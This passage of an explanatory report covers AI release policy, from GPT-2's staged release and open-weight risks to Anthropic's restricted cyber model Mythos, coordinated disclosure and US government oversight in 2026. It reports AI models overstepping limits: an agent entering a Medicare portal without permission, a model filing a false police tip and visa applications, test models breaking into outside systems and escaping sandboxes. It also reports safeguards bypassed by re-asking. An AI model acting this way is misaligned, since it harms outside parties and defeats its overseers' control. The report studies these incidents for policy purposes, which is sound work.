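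Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, had made a similar plan. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he promised to release his copy on 1 July unless someone gave him "a convincing reason not to". He decided against it after talking to other researchers, but this made no difference once the Brown students had published. If publishing was a mistake, this was an example of the unilateralist's curse, in which one party's decision to act defeats the restraint of others.

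OpenAI held back its own largest model for at least two more months. It explained in November that other groups had released larger models since August, but that it had continued with the plan to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process". The final stage therefore served mainly as practice and offered little protection. It also produced useful information by accident, because a comparable model was freely available during those months and OpenAI still found no strong evidence of misuse, at least among the people it could monitor.

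### Publicity stunt or rehearsal?

Critics thought OpenAI had made a modest advance sound frightening. The essay *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, in the online magazine The Gradient, describes GPT-2 as a scaled-up version of an earlier model and complains of a flurry of stories about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, took no position on whether withholding was right but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. The policy also hindered ordinary research. Gokaslan and colleagues tried several times, without success, to get details of the model and its evaluation from GPT-2's authors.

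Defenders cared less about GPT-2 than about its successors. They reasoned that if developers would someday have to withhold a dangerous model, it made sense to practise on one that probably wasn't dangerous. A second essay in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, argues that the field can only make sustainable progress if it considers how people might misuse a model. It rejects comparisons with Photoshop because fake media had never been so easy to make. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) sets out the case for release, but its author declined to say whether OpenAI should have released the model.

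The absence of observed misuse doesn't show whether staged release worked. The delay may have prevented misuse, the model may have been too weak to be worth misusing, or misuse may have gone undetected. The Brown release counts somewhat against the first explanation. I don't think anyone can tell which of the other two is right, and a weak model is a poor test of whether staged release would limit misuse of a strong one.

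As a rehearsal for later releases, GPT-2's staged release also influenced OpenAI less than its defenders might have hoped. The company kept its next major language models on its own servers and did not publish the weights of another one until August 2025. Jack Clark, who helped write the February 2019 announcement, later became wary of the reasoning behind it. Willison (2024) quotes his warning about using "imagined future risks" to justify present policy, since governments rarely give up powers once they have them. Clark still supports the original GPT-2 publication's request that governments monitor AI more systematically.

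### Norms for publishing AI research

OpenAI also wanted the field to agree on publication norms, and worked on them with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups. In 2021 the Partnership published *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, with two recommendations for each of three audiences:

- Researchers should disclose more in their papers, including possible harms, and make it normal to discuss the consequences of research.
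- Research leaders should review those consequences earlier in a project, and commend people who identify harmful ones.
- Conferences and journals should make engagement with consequences part of peer review, and set up a separate process for papers that raise particular risks.

All six were voluntary, and there seems to be no reliable count of who adopted them. They were also designed for a field that published its work. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and methods, citing competition as well as safety. When a company has a commercial reason to withhold details, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is following a safety norm. The Partnership moved on to guidance for companies that deploy large models.

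NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, had already tried a firmer approach in 2020, when it required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering possible harms as well as benefits. Authors who thought this didn't apply to their work could say so.

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) analysed a sample of the statements. They covered topics including bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, and varied in how specific and certain they were. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2022) collected the statements from the whole conference and concluded that a requirement to write them needs better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion. Researchers who want a paper accepted have little reason to describe its dangers vividly.

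NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement in 2021 with a checklist that asks, among many other questions, whether authors have discussed negative impacts. The statement probably made more researchers think about harm, but they wrote it after they had finished the work. Biologists had the same problem in 2011, when the security review of the bird flu papers came after the experiments.

### What changes when the weights are public

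A company that hosts a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its filters and withdraw the model. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect, but users can often undo that training cheaply.

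Staged release can therefore help a developer decide whether to release the next model, but it cannot undo earlier releases. OpenAI could learn from the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 before publishing a larger one. If the model released in August had turned out to be harmful, OpenAI could only have cancelled the November release.

A leak can also end the early stages of a release without the developer's consent. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

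On 14 August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over the model once the weights were released. GPT-2's staged release took nine months, though its ability to write passable fake news stories was much less dangerous.

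Those two weeks of safety work apparently achieved little. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models and so has an interest in this conclusion. But AISI had similar results with earlier open-weight models. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, the testers got around the refusal by asking again.

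Open weights also have advantages. Users can run a model privately, adapt it and rely on it not to change, and some safety research is impossible without the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report by an advocate of openness, describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava offline, using a model on their phones. Security teams benefit too. Axios reports that the AI company Hugging Face used the earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after safeguards prevented it from using leading American models for the task. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

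### Testing a model by making it worse

Since a developer can't control what happens to published weights, it makes sense to test what an attacker could turn them into. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls the method malicious fine-tuning. The researchers trained the model further to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they used tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they had it practise on security puzzles.

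OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions for these tests. The first was whether the altered model would reach "High" capability, a danger level defined in OpenAI's safety framework. It did not, and it performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was also below that level. The second was whether the release would significantly improve the biological abilities of open models in general. Another open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities already available in open models, and their results contributed to the decision to release it.

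This is a much better test than asking an unaltered model for help and counting the refusals. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and because the weights will stay in circulation, an attacker may later have better training methods or tools to use on them than OpenAI had in 2025.

The second question is about marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what people can already get. Comparing a model with public ones is sensible, and it does not rely on the weaker argument that somebody else will soon publish anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe reject. But small increases can add up. If every release were 5% more capable than the best model already available, each would look harmless by this test, but after ten releases the best open model would be 63% more capable. A developer therefore also needs an absolute limit, which OpenAI's first question provides.

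### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Another approach is to prevent a model from learning the dangerous material at all. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, trained models from scratch on the rest, and then attacked them with further training on the missing subject.

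Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had usually failed within a few dozen steps of this kind of attack. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of threat-related text. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. This resistance is a considerable improvement for open-weight models, because an attacker has to teach the model something new rather than just remove a safeguard.

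The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or connected them to a search tool. This limitation matters more as more people use models that browse the web. The models were also small, so it is unclear how well the results apply to the largest ones. The developer also has to choose what to filter before an expensive training run, when it may not know which knowledge will matter.

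The developers of Evo 2, a 2025 model trained on DNA sequences, excluded from its training data viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. The model performed poorly on those viruses, but Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, restored some of the missing ability with further training. The exclusion made misuse harder but did not rule it out, and it made the model less useful to people who study those viruses for good reasons.

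Filtering seems less promising for hacking, which depends heavily on general programming skill. *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's page about the model, attributes all of its improvement over GLM-5.2 to training after the main run. The page describes the hacking ability as emerging faster than expected, but "emerging" understates how deliberate the training was, since Axios reports that Z.ai had the model practise finding vulnerabilities. Because the skill came from practice, filtering the original training text would not have removed it.

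### How much time holding back can buy

The benefit of keeping a model closed lasts until an open model can do the same things. Recent estimates of how long that takes vary with the ability measured and the method used.

| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
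| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the leaders since January | 4 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the overall leader | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo, the US leader | 177 days |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it on 70 short tasks, but was nearly seven months behind on simulated attacks against whole networks. The lag in hacking had narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured for most of 2025. Fasano and colleagues suggest a similar lag for GLM-5.3, which they compare to a model that Anthropic had announced five months earlier and restricted to trusted defenders.

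The true lag may be longer than the shortest estimates. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for tests they have seen. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they never released.

These figures apply to a company deciding whether to publish the best model in the world. For anyone else, the relevant comparison is with the best open model. When Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had been available for nearly four weeks and scored higher on Raschka's measure (337 against 323). Keeping Ergo closed would have caused almost no delay, at least in the spread of general ability. Z.ai was better able to delay the spread of hacking skills, because GLM-5.3 was ahead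 of the other open models.

The lag also depends partly on when developers decide to publish. It is short because a few companies, most of them Chinese, publish strong models soon after training them. If they all waited three months longer, defenders would have roughly three more months, but any one of them could end the delay by publishing sooner.

A few months may be enough to fix a known flaw, but users also have to receive the fix. Firefox's developers publish repairs to its code before the updated browser reaches users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a test by the organisation's researchers in which GLM-5.3 turned those published repairs into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

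## Claude Mythos Preview: restricted access to a model that finds software flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, from public release because it judged the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it instead gave the model to about 50 organisations that run or maintain important software, so that they could repair their own flaws before attackers had anything similar.

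The danger was easier to demonstrate than with GPT-2. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

### From 50 partners to the public

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners |
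| 2 June | Announced about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | Released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted users |
| 12 June | Disabled both models after a US government order |
| 1 July | Began restoring access |
| October | Merged its two access programmes into one scheme with three tiers |
| November | Released Mythos 5.2 |

The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Cisco and JPMorgan, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the June group as covering industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

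Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 has classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for risky requests. When they flag a request about hacking, or almost anything about biology or chemistry, a weaker model called Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions had no such switch. Mythos 5 lacks the hacking safeguards, and at first only Glasswing partners could use it.

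The timing of the release is a little awkward. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release, and that to its knowledge no other developer had either. A week later it judged its own safeguards strong enough. The work on them may have been nearly finished on 2 June, but outsiders couldn't tell from the announcements.

Three days after the release, the US government used its export control powers to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those who worked for Anthropic. To comply, the company disabled the models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter did not detail its concern. Anthropic understood that somebody had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking it to read some code and fix the flaws. The company replied that other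 public models could find the same minor flaws without a bypass. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that it could reimpose them, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026).

Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that the October scheme combined Glasswing with a programme for security professionals who needed fewer safeguards. Mythos 5.2 followed a month later. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic's own tests suggested the model was better at finding flaws and less likely to break out of test environments.

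### How coordinated disclosure works

Anthropic reports the flaws it finds through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder privately warns the software maker and usually gives it 90 days to write a patch. If there is no patch by the deadline, the finder publishes the flaw anyway, because a maker with no deadline may never fix it.

Users then need time to install the patch before the details come out. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws, allows another 30 days for this if the maker meets the deadline (Willis, 2025). Since July 2025 it has also been testing an early notice that names the affected product within about a week of the report but gives no technical details. Users then know to expect a patch, though attackers also get a hint about where to look.

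When Glasswing began, Anthropic's policy was to wait 90 days after reporting a flaw before publishing its details, or about 45 days after the patch if the software's maker finished early. These deadlines work only if reports arrive slowly enough for someone to deal with each one.

### What the head start bought

Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic withheld most details of the findings to protect users who didn't have patches yet, so outsiders can't check the total.

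Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. By May, reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) were serious. If the same share of the rest are serious, the scan found nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

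Few of these had patches. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. It was still early in the 90-day window, and a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers were also already dealing with a large number of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

Anthropic's public dashboard tracks flaws of every severity in open-source software. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the May figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Patrick Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, recorded the September figures in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The latest figures come from Anthropic (2026).

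| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Known to have a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| Early September | 26,153 | – | 421 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

Between May and November, the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched just over three a day. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

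That figure probably overstates the problem. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some describe no real flaw, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But a patch protects only the users who install it. Anthropic also had a list of nearly 33,000 possible flaws that it had not yet reported, which would be very useful to anyone who stole it.

Anthropic says the delay comes from the human effort needed to check each finding. In October it launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, writes that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports through Glasswing and examined 34 of them. Nineteen were not security flaws, and the six he had confirmed were minor.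 The tool therefore speeds up reporting partly by shifting more of the checking to volunteers.

Garrity thinks Glasswing has achieved even less than the dashboard suggests. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) uses a detailed ledger that Anthropic publishes alongside the dashboard, and counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September. The dashboard shows 208 new patches over roughly the same period. Garrity noticed the mismatch in September. The ledger may be out of date, since Anthropic updates it in occasional batches, but a company that wants credit for its patches should count them consistently.

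Garrity's figures on severity are more damaging. Among the flaws in the ledger rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. But we would also expect few attacks if maintainers usually fixed the flaws before attackers learned of them, so this figure is weak evidence either way.

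Patching went much faster when the organisation that found a flaw also owned the code. Mozilla, for example, could fix Firefox without waiting for anyone else. Companies patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code, using Anthropic's public security tool with Claude Opus 4.7, which is also public. Some of the benefit of Glasswing may therefore have come from the push to look for flaws rather than from the restricted model.

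### How long the restriction held

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model without permission on the day Anthropic announced the programme. They kept using it regularly, though not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). They seem to have done little harm, but a more malicious group might have got in the same way.

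Competition was a bigger limit. Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. By one measure, OpenAI had already caught up. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. By mid-June, Anthropic was citing GPT-5.5 as a widely available model. Open-weight models took a little longer. GLM-5.3 arrived about five months after Mythos Preview.

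OpenAI also began to vary access by user. In August it offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model, and expanded Daybreak, its programme for giving defenders its security tools, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Days earlier it had delayed its next model, GPT-6 Astra, because it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given a general goal. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI confirmed the rating for Astra, the first model to reach it.

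OpenAI's public safeguards rely heavily on refusals. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to get round its hacking safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time against Astra and more than 99% of the time against Sol. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI monitors high-risk accounts more closely, so catching repeated attempts probably matters as much as refusing each one.

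AISI's latest results show how much the safeguards now have to prevent. On 1 December 2026, AISI described Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much better security than The Last Ones and no deliberate entry point. It tested three OpenAI models with their safeguards switched off. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the details.

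| Model | Runs that broke into the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

One GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to last "a lot longer". The models built and repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen before in its simulations. A real company would probably be harder to attack, because nobody was defending this network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

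Even so, in April it was remarkable that a model could break into a small, weakly defended network. Eight months later, a publicly released family of models could break into a hardened network if someone got past the models' safeguards. Defenders who had fixed every flaw Mythos Preview could find would still have to worry about flaws the newer models can find.

### The PHP leak

About 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 the security team Calif, with some help from AI, worked out how to exploit them and told the PHP Foundation. The worst flaw could let an attacker run programs on a web server without logging in.

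The maintainers planned to publish the patches on Thursday 22 October. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) describes how this plan failed two days early. An anonymous post about the flaws appeared on the forum Hacker News, and a screenshot of an attack tool also leaked. The post came down, but copies had already spread. The security company watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real, while acknowledging that "we were all supposed to wait until Thursday". PHP brought the release forward to 21 October.

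The day in between was confusing. Daubois found that the rumours were right about the severity but wrong about most of the details. People kept recommending one change to PHP's settings as a fix and never mentioned the stopgap that worked. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), website operators had to find out whether they ran PHP, where to get the patch and how to check that it had installed.

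Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches came out, so at least one attacker didn't need the leak. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October and reports mass activity soon after the release. Whittaker nevertheless concluded that website operators had largely escaped mass hacks.

Several people knew the secret, and any one of them could end the delay, as the unilateralist's curse would predict. The anonymous post is hard to defend, but WatchTowr has a better case because the rumour was already public and confirming it gave operators a reason to prepare. The early release was also less harmful than it looked, since waiting until Thursday would have given another day to attackers who were already active.

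The bugs of 2024 show maintainers with a long queue of reports the risk of leaving bugs unfixed. Leaving a bug alone was reasonable when nobody could exploit it, but AI has made that judgement less reliable. Some of the minor Glasswing findings may also turn out to be serious.

Anthropic is shortening its deadlines for flaws that it reports from 1 January 2027. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a limit of 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others and 7 for those that attackers are already exploiting. In most cases, makers who are close to a fix can ask for another 14 days. After a patch comes out, Anthropic will generally wait 30 days before publishing the full technical details.

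A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers with similar models will soon find the same flaws. But only 12% of reported flaws had patches in November, so a shorter deadline also makes Anthropic more likely to publish a flaw before anyone has fixed it. Anthropic promises to send reports no faster than maintainers can handle them. This should help, but more flaws will then wait on Anthropic's own list, where no deadline applies.

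### Objections to Glasswing

Garrity suspected early on that Glasswing was mainly marketing, because Anthropic announced thousands of serious flaws and offered little evidence. The security writer Bruce Schneier also objected that outsiders could not verify the claims, and that they made good publicity. Some independent evidence has since appeared. AISI tested the model, and Quartz notes that Mozilla and the security company Palo Alto Networks have publicly credited the model with finding far more flaws than their usual methods would have.

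Anthropic also publishes a hash of each finding, a digital fingerprint, before it reveals the details. Anyone can later check the details against the hash, so Anthropic can't rewrite a finding without anyone being able to tell. The hash doesn't prove that a flaw is serious, though, and the dates in the ledger come from Anthropic's own records. The model's ability seems real, but Garrity's severity figures suggest that Anthropic's early claims overstated how serious the flaws were.

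Another complaint is that the programme favoured large companies. A confidentiality agreement at first stopped partners from sharing what they found, and Tech Jacks Solutions reports that critics said this left smaller firms without timely protection. In May Anthropic began allowing partners to share findings with other security teams, open-source maintainers and the public. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that Anthropic was also preparing to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body, on the findings at the request of the governor of the Bank of England.

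The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* points out that hospitals, banks and transport companies all depend on open-source software. A repair to that software protects small organisations as well as large ones. This reply works well for shared code, but it doesn't help a small firm with flaws in software it wrote itself. Such a firm could use Anthropic's public tools, which at the time ran on weaker models.

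Anthropic also chose who would get protection first, and a company in that position may be tempted to favour its customers. Somebody had to choose while access was limited, and the order of 12 June is not an encouraging example of a government doing it. The order cut off all Mythos 5 users, including defenders, and the government gave no specific reason in its letter. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Published criteria and a way to appeal would make the choice easier to defend, whoever makes it.

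Restrictions can also hinder the people they are meant to help. Axios reports that many defenders found the leading models often refused their requests, and Anthropic acknowledged complaints that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad. Although 95% of sessions involved no switch to the weaker model, that figure is an average over all users. Security specialists presumably set off the classifiers far more often than other users.

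The June dispute shows why a more precise filter is hard to build. If Anthropic's account is right, the request that alarmed the government was to read some code and fix its flaws, which is what a defender would ask. Vetted access avoids this problem by judging the user instead of the request. But like the scheme for Microsoft's screening data, it may favour applicants from well-known institutions.

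### Restriction as time to build safeguards

Anthropic kept models of this class from the public for nine weeks, while people patched software flaws and worked on the classifiers that safeguard the models. The classifier work, done mostly by Anthropic staff, made more progress than the patching, which depended on maintainers all over the world, many of them volunteers. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that makes the model behave as if it had no safeguards, and didn't find one. AISI made some progress towards one in a brief test.

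Anthropic expects somebody to succeed eventually, so it keeps customers' data for 30 days to spot attacks and shut them down. This is a sensible use of the control that a developer loses when it publishes the weights, but it doesn't address harm that a model causes during testing, before any customer has it.

Classifiers on Anthropic's servers can't stop an attacker who downloads a comparable model, so only patches and other defences help. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, Anthropic knew of about 421 patches from a scan that had found more than 26,000 possible flaws. The partners had probably fixed far more in their own software, but nobody has published a total. Five months was much too short to fix most of the flaws found in open-source software.

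At the rate maintainers worked between May and November, another five months of restriction would have produced only about 500 more patches. More people to check reports and write fixes would have helped more. Anthropic partnered in the spring with Alpha-Omega, a project that supports open-source maintainers, but reports were already piling up by then. A developer planning a similar restriction should probably pay for people to check reports and write fixes before it starts scanning.

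## Outside oversight of frontier AI companies

Anthropic decided on its own that Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release and, nine weeks later, that its safeguards were good enough. A university biologist with an NIH grant can't make that kind of decision alone. During 2026 the White House, Congress and campaign groups argued about who besides the developer should check the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, and whether an outsider should be able to stop one.

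### Why grant conditions have little hold

A funding condition binds only people who want the money. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that in late September OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. By comparison, the 2019 federal grant for building mirror cells was worth $4 million. Withholding grants of that size would make no difference to a company that raises thousands of times as much.

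Putting the condition on buyers, as the US government did with synthetic DNA, also wouldn't help much. Federally funded biologists buy a large share of the world's synthetic DNA but make up a tiny part of the market for AI.

Investors could set their own safety conditions, and Anthropic's leaked prospectus gave them a reason to by warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But they would share the profits from an early release and bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe.

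Government contracts are the closest equivalent to a grant condition, because a department can require tests before it buys. But a company can turn down a contract, and a government may use its buying power for purposes other than safety. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says the US government penalised Anthropic for trying to negotiate the terms of a contract for classified systems. OpenAI signed a contract with the Defense Department the next day.

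### Voluntary review with a threat behind it

The main federal alternative is voluntary testing. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a framework for the government to review frontier models before release if their developers agree. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes the order as reviving a review that Trump had ended 17 months earlier, when he revoked President Biden's order requiring developers to share safety test results. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) reports that the order also aimed to reduce burdensome regulation. That aim helps explain why the review is optional.

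The review soon looked less optional. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI then launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic and that government approval had become normal practice.

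Members of both parties objected to how officials were making these decisions. Two Democrats and two Republicans sent a letter asking for the legal basis of the June order, the technical evaluations behind it and the criteria for restoring access (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). In August, five Democratic senators complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026). They argued in their letter that a rigorous and predictable process needs a statute (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

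The administration had created something close to a licensing system, but without a published test or a way to appeal. The administration could at least act fast. The June order came three days after Anthropic released the models, and a formal regulator may struggle to move as quickly.

### Harm before release

Several incidents in 2026 contradicted the assumption behind reviewing models at release, which is that a model does little harm while it stays inside the company.

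In June an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal for Medicare data without permission. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

In July a Claude model that Anthropic was running internally sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police complained that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that another Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, which prompted the first action by the White House's AI task force. By mid-October the task force was telling developers to report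 such incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic also disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

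The known damage from these incidents was small, but a review at release could not have prevented most of them, because they happened while the developer was still testing the model or using it internally. Some larger risks also arise before release. A thief could steal an unreleased model's weights, and a developer could use a badly behaved model to help build the next one.

Testing itself caused several of the incidents, which complicates the case for regulators to require more of it. A rule that requires tests of hacking ability should also require the developer to cut the test system off from the internet and check that the isolation works. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in October and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

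In November, some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to stop releasing their strongest models. According to Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), many employees no longer believed that these models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use only, and others wanted training to stop. Keeping a model internal would prevent misuse by customers, but the company's own AI agents could still escape their limits. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Rules that apply only at release would also not cover it.

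### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of Elon Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as deployment.
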